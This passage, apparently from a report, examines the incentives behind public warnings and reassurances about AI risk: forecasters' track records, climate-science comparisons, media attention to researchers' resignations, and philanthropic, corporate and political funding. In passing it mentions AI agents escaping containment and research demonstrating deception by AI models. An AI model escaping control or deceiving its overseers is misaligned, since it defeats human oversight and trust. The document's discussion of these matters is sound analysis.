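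A forecaster's reputation can also suffer before anyone knows who was right. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superhuman. During 2025, the scenario's main forecasters pushed back their dates for a key milestone, as FutureSearch shows. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated the change as proof that national policy rested on a myth. In early 2026, two of the forecasters moved their dates earlier. Todd puts actual progress at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in the scenario, which makes the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts he examined.

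The forecasters behind the scenario complained that newspapers had misread them. In a reply copied on Longterm Wiki, they said they had never been confident that AI would match people across the board in 2027. That was their mode, the single most likely year. Several newspapers compared it with a later median, the year by which the forecasters thought the milestone had an even chance of arriving. The two can be years apart even if the forecaster's view has not changed. A researcher who saw this coverage might well leave dates out of their next warning.

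People who give warnings sometimes face the hardest questions from their own side. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines the record of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to argue that AI will probably kill everyone. Its author felt that newcomers to effective altruism knew about Yudkowsky's contributions but not his failed predictions. The author also had the impression that a "dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief" had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage.

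### Admitting a mistake

By late 2026, several forecasters had said publicly that they had been wrong, mostly because they had underestimated how fast AI would progress. Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. These new forecasts could also be wrong.

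Todd admitted being wrong about things that had already happened. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 percent by September. He had also given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off".

Such admissions are to forecasters' credit, but they may be less damaging than they seem. After Todd published an article in March 2025, critics accused him of believing AI companies' hype. By showing that he had been too cautious, he showed that those critics had been further off. Admitting an error is also easier when many others are admitting the same one. It would be more damaging for someone to say "I was seriously wrong" about a danger they had spent years warning of, because their own supporters would be the most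 disappointed.

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics. Those whose forecasts were wrong changed their minds less than their own earlier estimates implied they should. Many said they had been right about everything except the timing, or that the event had almost happened. Some said they had made "the right mistake", because overestimating a threat was better than underestimating it. The experts journalists consulted most were, if anything, less accurate than the rest, so poor forecasting had evidently not ended their careers.

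The excuse about timing is especially useful in arguments about AI. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that claims about imminent superintelligence combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. People whose predicted date passes without superintelligence can still claim they were right about the direction, and sceptics overtaken by progress can claim they only ever doubted the speed.

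### The comparison with climate science

Researchers have looked for a tendency towards reassurance most thoroughly in climate science, where they can compare old projections with measurements. Hansen attributed part of this tendency to what he called the "John Mercer effect". In 1978 Mercer warned that global warming could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called this warning alarmist as more authoritative, and he believed that those who preached caution got funding more easily. He also described testifying in a lawsuit by car manufacturers against California's air regulator. Their lawyer challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He couldn't immediately name one, although glaciologists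 had expressed deep concern to him in conversations and emails.

Hansen's evidence was mostly his own experience. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) went further by reviewing studies that had compared projections with what later happened. Many of the projections came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In one of these studies, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr found in 2008 that the sea had risen faster than two of the previous three IPCC reports had predicted, according to the French-language Canadian news site Pieuvre. A 2009 synthesis of hundreds of studies found that scientists had underestimated what would happen on several subjects and overestimated it on none.

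*Climate change prediction* concludes that scientists had been conservative, especially in the IPCC's reports on physical science, although it notes some less frequent overestimates. Brysse and colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama", and used Arctic ozone loss and the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet as case studies. They traced it to scientific norms such as restraint, dispassion and moderation. In their account, scientists who fear no one can still lean towards reassurance because they are trying to follow these norms.

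However, a run of low projections does not show why they were low. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres this century. It left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because it had no way to evaluate them, and it told readers so. Hansen objected that the public would take the range as a complete forecast. He was probably right about that, but a gap in scientific knowledge would produce a low number even if every scientist spoke freely.

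Other scientists objected to Hansen's alternative. He supposed that ice sheets would raise the sea by 1 centimetre between 2005 and 2015 and that the amount would double every decade, which gives about 5 metres by 2095. Three-quarters of that rise comes after 2075, so most scientists who judged the scenario in 2007 would not live to see the result. Hansen admitted that he could not prove the doubling time. Contributors to a discussion on the climate website RealClimate (2008) saw value in considering very high rates of rise, but thought it wrong to present an untested hypothesis as an established theory. An article on BioEd Online reported that his impatience with scientific caution had dismayed some colleagues. Their dismay was a small penalty for alarm, but they may have been right that he had gone beyond his evidence.

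There are good reasons to doubt that AI researchers lean the same way. Climate scientists can check their forecasts against decades of temperature and sea level measurements, but no comparable record exists for forecasts of AI catastrophe. Forecasts of what AI can do are easier to check, but their errors have not consistently leaned in one direction. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that respondents to an earlier survey of AI experts had expected six milestones too early and six too late. Most of the people on Keenable's list expected too much, while most of the forecasters Todd checked over the 18 months to October 2026 expected too little.

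Even the recent underestimates may have little to do with reticence. The people who underestimated progress most included superforecasters, whose reputations depend on accurate predictions about world events and who gain nothing by reassuring people. Todd attributes his own errors to uncertainty about whether a recent acceleration would last and to a misunderstanding of how test scores grow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined forecasters' reasons for their estimates on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some had not extended the existing trend. Others had overestimated AI companies' reticence, expecting them to avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks and so attract scrutiny.

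### Keeping score on both sides

The obvious remedy is to have people on both sides make dated forecasts and to publish how they turned out. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, does this with its own predictions. It counts 31 of the 59 predictions in its 2018 to 2024 editions as hits, 8 as partly right and 20 as misses.

However, a simple count of correct predictions would favour reassurance. As the State of AI Report notes, someone who predicts that nothing unusual will happen will score well but tell readers nothing. If the chance of an AI disaster were 5 percent every year (an invented number), someone who predicted each January that none would occur that year would have about an even chance of being right 13 years in a row.

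A better test would use the nearer-term claims on which a reassurance depends. Aaronson's colleagues could have signed and dated their list of warning signs and noted how much each one would change their minds. When AI agents began to escape from containment, anyone could have asked these colleagues whether their views had changed. Marcus has already given his critics a claim they can check by a set date, writing that artificial general intelligence is not coming in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. The two sides would still have to agree on what counts as general intelligence.

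Comparisons are fairest when everybody answers the same questions. Todd made some of his forecasts for LEAP, a forecasting panel that asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Asking everyone the same questions also solves part of the problem with the existing lists, because a person who expects little from AI must give a number that can turn out too low. A later section explains how scoring rules can reward honest probabilities.

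Forecasters should not be the only people to grade their own work. Luu reports that admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86 percent accuracy, but Luu checked the same predictions and found only 7 percent. Publishing the assumptions behind a forecast date also helps. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need and when it would become affordable. A 2023 update by Tom Davidson moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Because the model's assumptions were public, John Crox could compare them in 2025 with data since 2020, without waiting for 2043.

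Published forecasting records cover only people who make forecasts, and those who expect to do badly are the least likely to volunteer. A parliamentary committee could address this by asking every expert witness on AI, including those who think the danger is small, to submit a few dated predictions with their testimony. It could then publish the results before inviting them back.

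## Attention as a reward for alarming claims

Attention is usually the quickest reward for a public warning. In the threshold formula, it is part of *a*, the reward that comes whether or not the warning proves right. A journalist chooses to report the warning, or a social media feed shows it to people, who click on it and share it. The researcher may then gain followers, speaking invitations, book sales or a chance to be heard by politicians.

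Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic followed most of these steps. Lambert (2026) writes in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting. Lambert, an AI researcher, suspects that Coxon also asked safety advocacy groups to amplify the post, a practice Lambert calls normal. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had described the risk as "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence.

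Attention could change what the public hears in three ways. Journalists may prefer alarmed researchers to calm ones, researchers may sharpen their words to get noticed, and researchers may come to believe what their audiences applaud. The first alone would give the public a lopsided picture, even if every researcher in the news said exactly what they thought. If 10 researchers in a hypothetical group of 100 expected a catastrophe, and journalists quoted each of them five times as often as each of the others, those 10 would provide more than a third of the quotations.

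### Whom journalists quote

In its AI coverage before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the American press mostly quoted people from companies. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles about AI that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Business sources appeared in 155 of them and activists in eight. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

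An article's tone was closely tied to its sources. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71 percent mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12 percent of those that cited nobody with such a stake. Seven of the eight articles that featured activists mainly stressed costs. However, a journalist already writing a critical story may seek out critics, so the sources did not necessarily set the tone.

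Industry sources still dominated news coverage of AI after ChatGPT's release. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat 2024) found that 67 percent of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles from early 2024 worked in commercial technology. Academics get a smaller share. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* found that very few of the most cited AI academics in Britain and the United States received most of the group's news mentions.

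None of these counts measures how worried the quoted people were. Sorting sources by employer, for example, would put Evan Hubinger, who works for an AI company, in the same category as a salesperson. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the answers as "a very different story" from the warnings of extinction in the headlines. This is consistent with journalists favouring alarmed researchers, but a researcher who worries most about misinformation may still think extinction is possible.

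Some commentators are sure that editors favour alarm. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* complained in 2023 that prestigious outlets had begun promoting "populist scaremongering". It cited a New York Times essay warning that AI would master people unless they mastered it, and a TIME essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. These two opinion essays show that alarmed writers can get published in famous outlets, but not that they do so more easily than calm ones.

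A larger study, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), suggests that much of the negativity in AI coverage has little to do with AI. Piper and Pearman collected 12,924 articles published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models to identify each story's moral and tone. North American stories about AI were more likely to carry a cautionary moral than stories from elsewhere, and 33 percent of them were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. But 41 percent of the North American articles that were not mainly about AI were negative. Adjusting for tone reduced the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions from 15 percentage points to 5. AI researchers with bad news may have an advantage with North American editors, but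 probably no more than doctors or economists with bad news do.

Promises about AI also attract journalists. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies that found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" of AI in the news. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, the researcher Felix Simon said journalists tend to take developers' claims at face value. Anthropic's reputation for caution did not bring it much coverage in 2025. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a study of 12,000 articles, found that OpenAI received 22 percent of all coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4 percent. ChatGPT's popularity probably explains much of the difference.

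Editors may simply favour conflict. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between 2020 and 2023. The study found less hype than critics had supposed and more stories about power struggles over AI. Such stories need people on both sides. Ed Zitron has built a large audience by attacking the AI industry, and the public radio station KQED made a programme about the sceptical book *The AI Con*.

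### What readers click on and share

The best evidence about readers comes from Upworthy, a website that pioneered clickbait. It randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and recorded how many clicked. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) obtained data on 22,743 of these experiments, run between January 2013 and April 2015, and analysed the 12,448 that compared at least two different headlines. Visitors saw these headlines more than 205 million times and clicked about 2.8 million times.

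In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39 percent, so an extra negative word would bring about 142 clicks per 10,000 views instead of 139. An editor with millions of readers would want those clicks, but the difference is too small for a researcher choosing between "worrying" and "interesting" to notice.

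Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words associated with fear would increase clicks, but these words slightly reduced them. Words associated with sadness increased clicks, and the result for anger was inconclusive. The most common negative words in the headlines were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which are much milder than a forecast of extinction. The experiments also compared different wordings of the same story, whereas an editor covering AI often has to choose between different stories and different experts.

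Sharing may work differently from clicking, because people click in private but share in front of their friends. Robertson and colleagues suggest that this could explain why earlier studies linked fear and anger to sharing. A review of that research in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* reports that anger and anxiety make people more likely to share something, while sadness makes them less likely to. So alarming claims probably benefit more from shares than from clicks. But the same review found that awe also spreads well, which would help claims that AI will cure cancer. It also reports that positive news tends to spread more widely than negative news, whereas *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* found the opposite.

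### Why most warnings went unnoticed

Lambert wrote in September 2026 that "fear sells" and called fear the simplest story, one that people cannot look away from. Yet people had ignored earlier warnings for years. Lambert himself compares those warnings to matches struck on damp ground, because they faded without spreading beyond their own community. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post criticizing its safety culture drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril" and drew about 1 million views. Coxon's post, seven months later, passed 100 million.

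The message was much the same each time, so the audience must have changed. Lambert thinks recent AI breakthroughs, such as OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, had convinced people outside the industry that they should care. Lichtenberg points to growing opposition to data centres, which had turned many voters against AI companies before Coxon spoke. Public interest can also fall. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes interviews with 20 people who work on AI safety and governance, at a time when policymakers seemed to have stopped listening to them.

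Attention can influence someone's decision to speak only if they expect to get it. Until September 2026, a little-known researcher had no good reason to expect an audience like Coxon's, and Lambert believes Coxon didn't expect it either. Anyone who resigns now may well hope for a similar audience.

The engineer Bryan Cantrill thinks experts should be much more careful about spreading fear. In *The contagion of fear* (The Observation Deck, 2026), he confesses that as a first-year student he and some friends ran into a crowded computer lab and announced, as a prank, that a virus was spreading. People screamed, pulled out cables and lost their work. When the pranksters tried to explain, some victims refused to believe them. Cantrill argues that the public has to trust experts on technical matters, and that fear spread by experts travels much more easily than any evidence that follows. The number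 of frightened experts then "becomes its own kind of evidence", although many may have caught the fear from one another.

This is a good reason not to count frightened experts as independent witnesses, but it isn't a reason to think them wrong. Cantrill knew that there was no virus, but nobody knows that AI is safe. His case against extinction rests on a separate argument, that AI can act in the physical world only as far as people let it. Lichtenberg makes the more neutral point, drawing on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. This can happen with a true warning as easily as with a false one. Cantrill also wants experts to be most cautious when they are raising an alarm. If they all did this, the public would hear fewer false alarms, but it would also hear later about real dangers, as may have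 happened with sea level.

### Whether applause changes the speaker

Experimental evidence from outside the AI debate suggests that approval changes how people talk. The British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* summarises research by the psychologist Molly Crockett and colleagues, who found that likes and shares "teach" social media users to express more outrage. Users with politically moderate networks were the most sensitive to this encouragement. Andrew Ng describes the same process in his account of people who grew more alarmist as others praised them. But it is easier to express more outrage than to raise a probability estimate, and a scientist whose colleagues are reading may be more careful than the average user.

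Stronger wording can be just as accurate. Hubinger wrote "kill all humans", where many people in AI safety use the vaguer term "existential risk". His phrase is far more frightening, but Lambert, who thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, credited him with being clear.

There is less evidence that researchers come to believe what others applaud. Lambert argues that working at a frontier lab will "inevitably distort" anyone's understanding of technical progress. He says that he and his friends at other organisations see a "religious energy" in people at the labs, especially Anthropic. These are impressions, and they concern approval from colleagues more than attention from the public. Lab employees also see new models before outsiders do, so they may be more worried because they know more. Lambert concedes that many of them have forecast AI's abilities better than he has.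 To separate the two explanations, someone would have to record researchers' private estimates before and after they became well known, and compare them with those of colleagues who had seen the same models but stayed obscure.

### Critics who amplify hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, argues that critics can advertise what they criticise. In 2021 he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that, as *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) puts it, "both needs and feeds" the hype around a technology. When a critic accepts a company's claims about its product and then describes how terrible the consequences will be, the critic gets a more dramatic story and the company gets independent support for its claim that the product works.

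*To Be, Or Not To Be?* applies the idea to software that supposedly reads people's emotions from their faces. People do not all express emotions in the same way, and there is little scientific basis for thinking that software can read them. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick dissidents out of a crowd with great accuracy. A law based on that fear might ban the software at protests but still let employers reject job applicants because of its mistakes. Such a law would also support the manufacturers' claim that their product can tell what people feel.

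Vinsel extended the argument to generative AI in 2023, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*. He compared Sam Altman's prediction that AI would eclipse the agricultural and industrial revolutions with an open letter asking for a six-month pause because more powerful AI would threaten humanity. The two sides, he wrote, were "united in promoting feverish visions of the future". According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he has since made a similar complaint about academics, saying that those who publicly deplore the harms of technology often choose to study the latest fashionable invention, which few people use yet, and neglect the technologies that are hurting people now.

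Vinsel's argument is most persuasive when the technology cannot do what its makers say. It is less persuasive about general AI, since the open letter was about systems more powerful than those of 2023, and AI has since produced breakthroughs such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. A warning may make a company's product sound impressive and still be true. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) goes further and accuses companies of spreading such warnings on purpose. This accusation is more about money than attention.

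### The price of being noticed

Attention also attracts attacks, which count toward s, the immediate sanction for warning. Lambert reports that after Coxon resigned, several factions scapegoated him, using details of his account and his personal life. Cantrill brought up his age, 27, and called him an expert only in the contagion of fear. A label can also outlast the news story. Techdirt published a list of influential "AI doomers" it held responsible for making doomsday scenarios mainstream, and anyone who searches for those names years later can still find it.

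Sceptics describe much the same treatment. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences* says that people who question the industry's claims are called Luddites, that journalists often leave them out of coverage until a technology's harms are obvious, and that some have suffered "severe career consequences".

Researchers differ in how much they enjoy publicity and how much abuse they can stand, so two who privately agree may make opposite decisions about talking to a reporter. If those who dislike publicity mostly stay away, journalists will hear from the boldest people on each side, and readers may think the field is more divided and more certain than it is.

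## Money behind warnings and money behind reassurance

Few AI researchers will have an audience like Coxon's, but nearly all need a salary or a grant. A handful of philanthropists pay for much of the independent work on AI's dangers. The companies that build AI have far more money and employ many of the people best placed to judge the risk.

### Who pays for what

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, is for Resolution,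 a new organisation that will do alignment research.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists eleven funders. Its rough estimates of their spending total about $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. Coefficient accounts for about 56 percent of that, down from nearly three-quarters in 2025. Some of the new money comes from the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing for AI safety in 2025, but the bulletin's estimate for 2026 is $250 million.

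Company shares are worth far more than these grants. According to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026), Anthropic's employees held about $232 billion of stock when the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. That is an average of $44 million across 5,300 people, although the early hires have much more than the rest. One percent of those shares would be worth more than a year's grants from all eleven funders. The comparison is a little unfair because funders make grants every year, whereas the shares' value built up over five years and could fall.

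Companies and their investors also spend money on elections, on both sides of the argument about regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The network has raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $50 million of this, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million.

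A rival network built around the nonprofit Public First Action wants stronger safeguards. The group said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). In July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift of $20 million, on condition that the group use neither gift to influence elections. Dario Amodei and other Anthropic employees gave about $3.2 million of their own money to the network's election committees, as Citation Needed's *Public First* shows.

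| Money | Latest figure | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic grants for AI safety | About $1.8 billion expected in 2026 | Research, salaries and new organisations, mostly outside the companies |
| Anthropic employees' shares | $232 billion in November 2026 | The work and loyalty of about 5,300 people |
| Leading the Future | $80.8 million raised | Campaigns for candidates who favour light regulation |
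| Public First Action | More than $100 million raised | Campaigns for safeguards and for candidates who support them |

The political money had little visible effect on who won. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that committees linked to the industry spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, and that most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost. In the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary in New York, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Observers told him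 the industry had realised how unpopular it was.

Employees don't always share the politics of the people who pay them. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff who made political donations sided with Anthropic over their own leaders.

### Do grants reward alarm?

Holman and Bruner's simulation showed that a funder can sway a field through selection alone. In AI research, a funder could do this by supporting people who are already worried. The choice of topics can also sway the field. If a funder pays for experiments that look for deception by AI models, but not for studies of why such deception might do little harm, the literature will lean towards alarm even if every paper is honest. Funding distorts what researchers say when a grantee who hopes for renewal hesitates to report that a danger has shrunk.

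A nonprofit's hesitation to report that a danger is smaller than it had thought should be stronger when one funder provides most of its money. As an invented example, suppose a nonprofit gets $8 million a year from a single funder, and its staff think such a report would lower the chance of renewal from 90 to 70 percent. The report would cost them $1.6 million on average. If they instead had eight funders giving $1 million each, and only one would react this way, it would cost them $200,000. The incentive depends on what the staff expect, so it can exist even if the funder has no wish to punish anyone.

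Very few people make decisions about AI safety grants. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

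Grantees also know what their funder thinks. The head of Coefficient's AI safety grantmaking wrote that people who took short timelines to powerful AI seriously were "looking increasingly correct". Years earlier, Open Philanthropy had set up a team to investigate the beliefs behind its spending. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls that the hypotheses the team was testing were summarized as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." A funder deserves credit for examining its assumptions, but an outside researcher could easily guess which answers would justify a larger AI budget.

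Bass (2026), a critic of the safety movement, alleged in a social media post that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation holds a large amount of Anthropic stock, and that the safety groups it funds therefore need Anthropic to survive. He also alleged that the same money pays for journalism that frightens people about AI. He called the result a "doom machine" that grows as Anthropic grows.

Even if Bass were right about the money, his two complaints conflict. A grantee who wanted the stock to rise would have reason to go easy on Anthropic, and also to avoid causing a panic that led governments to halt AI development. The incentive he describes would favour warning about AI in general while reassuring people about one company.

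The same problem could become much larger. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many employees may give too, and nonprofits are already preparing for the money. But the founders' pledge is voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*), so a safety group that hopes for some of the money has a reason not to offend them. This does not seem to have kept everyone quiet so far. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

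Coefficient's account of its work partly answers the critics. Coefficient says it still turns down many proposals, including good ones, and thinks most of its AI work would be worthwhile even if powerful AI were a long way off. A critic could accept this second point, which is about timing, and still think that grantees have a reason to overstate the danger. Coefficient also pays for measurement, which is a better answer. It recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and can report a slowdown as easily as a speed-up.

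Grantees can also reasonably reply that raising alarm is a poor way to get rich, since a capable safety researcher who cared mainly about money would join a frontier lab. Coefficient also says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, so a skilled researcher who displeases one grantmaker has other options. The argument is weaker for people who could not get a job at a lab, and for managers who would have to dismiss their staff if a grant ended. It also doesn't address the possibility that funders may select researchers who are already alarmed.

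### Does company money reward reassurance?

Industry funding probably rewards a mixture of boasting and reassurance. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* describes a "novelty trap", in which investors expect quick returns, so researchers exaggerate the speed and inventiveness of their work and play down safety and reliability problems. The ideal AI system in this account is extremely powerful and perfectly safe, so saying that AI is weak disappoints funders as much as saying that it is dangerous.

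The best-known attempt to measure how much academics depend on this money is *The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2020), which compares large technology companies with the tobacco industry. The Abdallas examined the CVs of 135 computer science professors who worked on AI at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They looked for grants, fellowships and other support from 14 companies, including Google's parent company, Microsoft and OpenAI. They could not tell whether 52 of the professors had received any. Of the other 83, 48 (58 percent) had received such support at some point.

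This shows that company money was common at four elite departments, but not that it changed what anyone said. The Abdallas did not test whether funded professors were more reassuring about AI than unfunded ones. Companies want to work with the best-known researchers, so the figure might be high even if no company cared about the researchers' opinions. A small fellowship from years earlier also counted the same as a large current grant, and professors who list their funding may differ from those who don't.

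Medical researchers have made the comparison that is missing for AI, both in the cancer-drug study that Goldman cites and in a large review by Lundh and colleagues. The review, *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report favourable results for the treatment and 34 percent more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

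A drug company can honestly get good results by testing only its most promising drugs, but that would not make the conclusions more favorable than the results. Some of the gap between conclusions and results therefore looks like distortion, although the company might also have chosen researchers who were already optimists. This comparison would be hard to repeat for AI risk, because there are no trial results against which to check a researcher's conclusion that extinction is unlikely.

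Companies also choose which safety topics their researchers work on. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 percent were about making better use of human feedback in training, which can also make a chatbot more useful to customers. Only one was an attempt to build a demonstration of deception or similar misbehaviour in an AI model, and none focused on the risks of AI systems interacting with each other. The count leaves out unpublished work and anything published after July 2024. Anthropic has since published several unflattering demonstrations with its own models, so company funding does not always prevent researchers from publishing unfavourable results.

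One possible remedy is to pool money from different kinds of funders. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme with £27 million from several governments, philanthropists and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. A researcher funded from this pool has less reason to please any one contributor. But the contributors may share some preferences, such as favouring research that makes AI safer to build over research on whether to build it.

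### Do companies warn in order to sell?

The heads of AI companies are among the people warning of extinction, which suggests that company money does not reward only reassurance. Critics such as Ng and Kayser-Bril think the warnings are good for business. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies to three versions of this charge: that the warnings advertise the product, that they distract people from present harms, and, in the most popular version, that they lead to regulation favouring a few large firms.

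Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI, calls all three "clearly false". He argues that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, also turned to activism that year, and he had never worked for a major AI company. By contrast, LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. Alexander also cites a survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad.

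This is strong evidence that AI companies are not the only source of the fear. It is weaker evidence that outsiders are "just as concerned", because Alexander does not compare the academics in the survey with company employees who answered the same questions. The Abdallas' figures also suggest that not all academics are outsiders. And the people he lists who left companies to warn the public are by definition worried.

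His other main argument is that company leaders held these views before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He did not work in technology at the time. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he hoped competing AI organisations could learn to cooperate on safety. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs to prevent an arms race. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

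These records are the best part of Alexander's reply, because nobody in 2013 could have been trying to raise the share price of a company that did not exist. The disagreement has also lasted. In 2026 Amodei's company gave money to a group that wants stronger safeguards, while Brockman paid for campaigns against strict regulation. Both men acted much as one would have predicted from what Hedley remembers of 2017.

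But a sincere belief can become useful later. Amodei's early worries cannot explain how often his company mentions them now, or to whom. The view that AI is dangerous, and that careful people should therefore build it first, also justifies founding an AI company. Each Anthropic founder has shares worth about $19.9 billion, which would make it painful to decide that they were wrong about building it first.

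Finally, Alexander argues that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", because frightening the public can lead to strict laws and make a company unpopular. If fear sold AI, other companies that profit from AI would probably use it too, but many of their leaders have played down the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AI as capable as people, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

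Anthropic's filing for its share offering is another test of whether warnings of extinction are meant to raise the share price, since investors are the people such warnings would most need to impress. Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and found only a brief mention of existential risk. He thought the company was trying to sound as normal as possible and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings are a sales pitch, at least to investors. It also suggests that Anthropic is more reticent about the danger when money is directly at stake.

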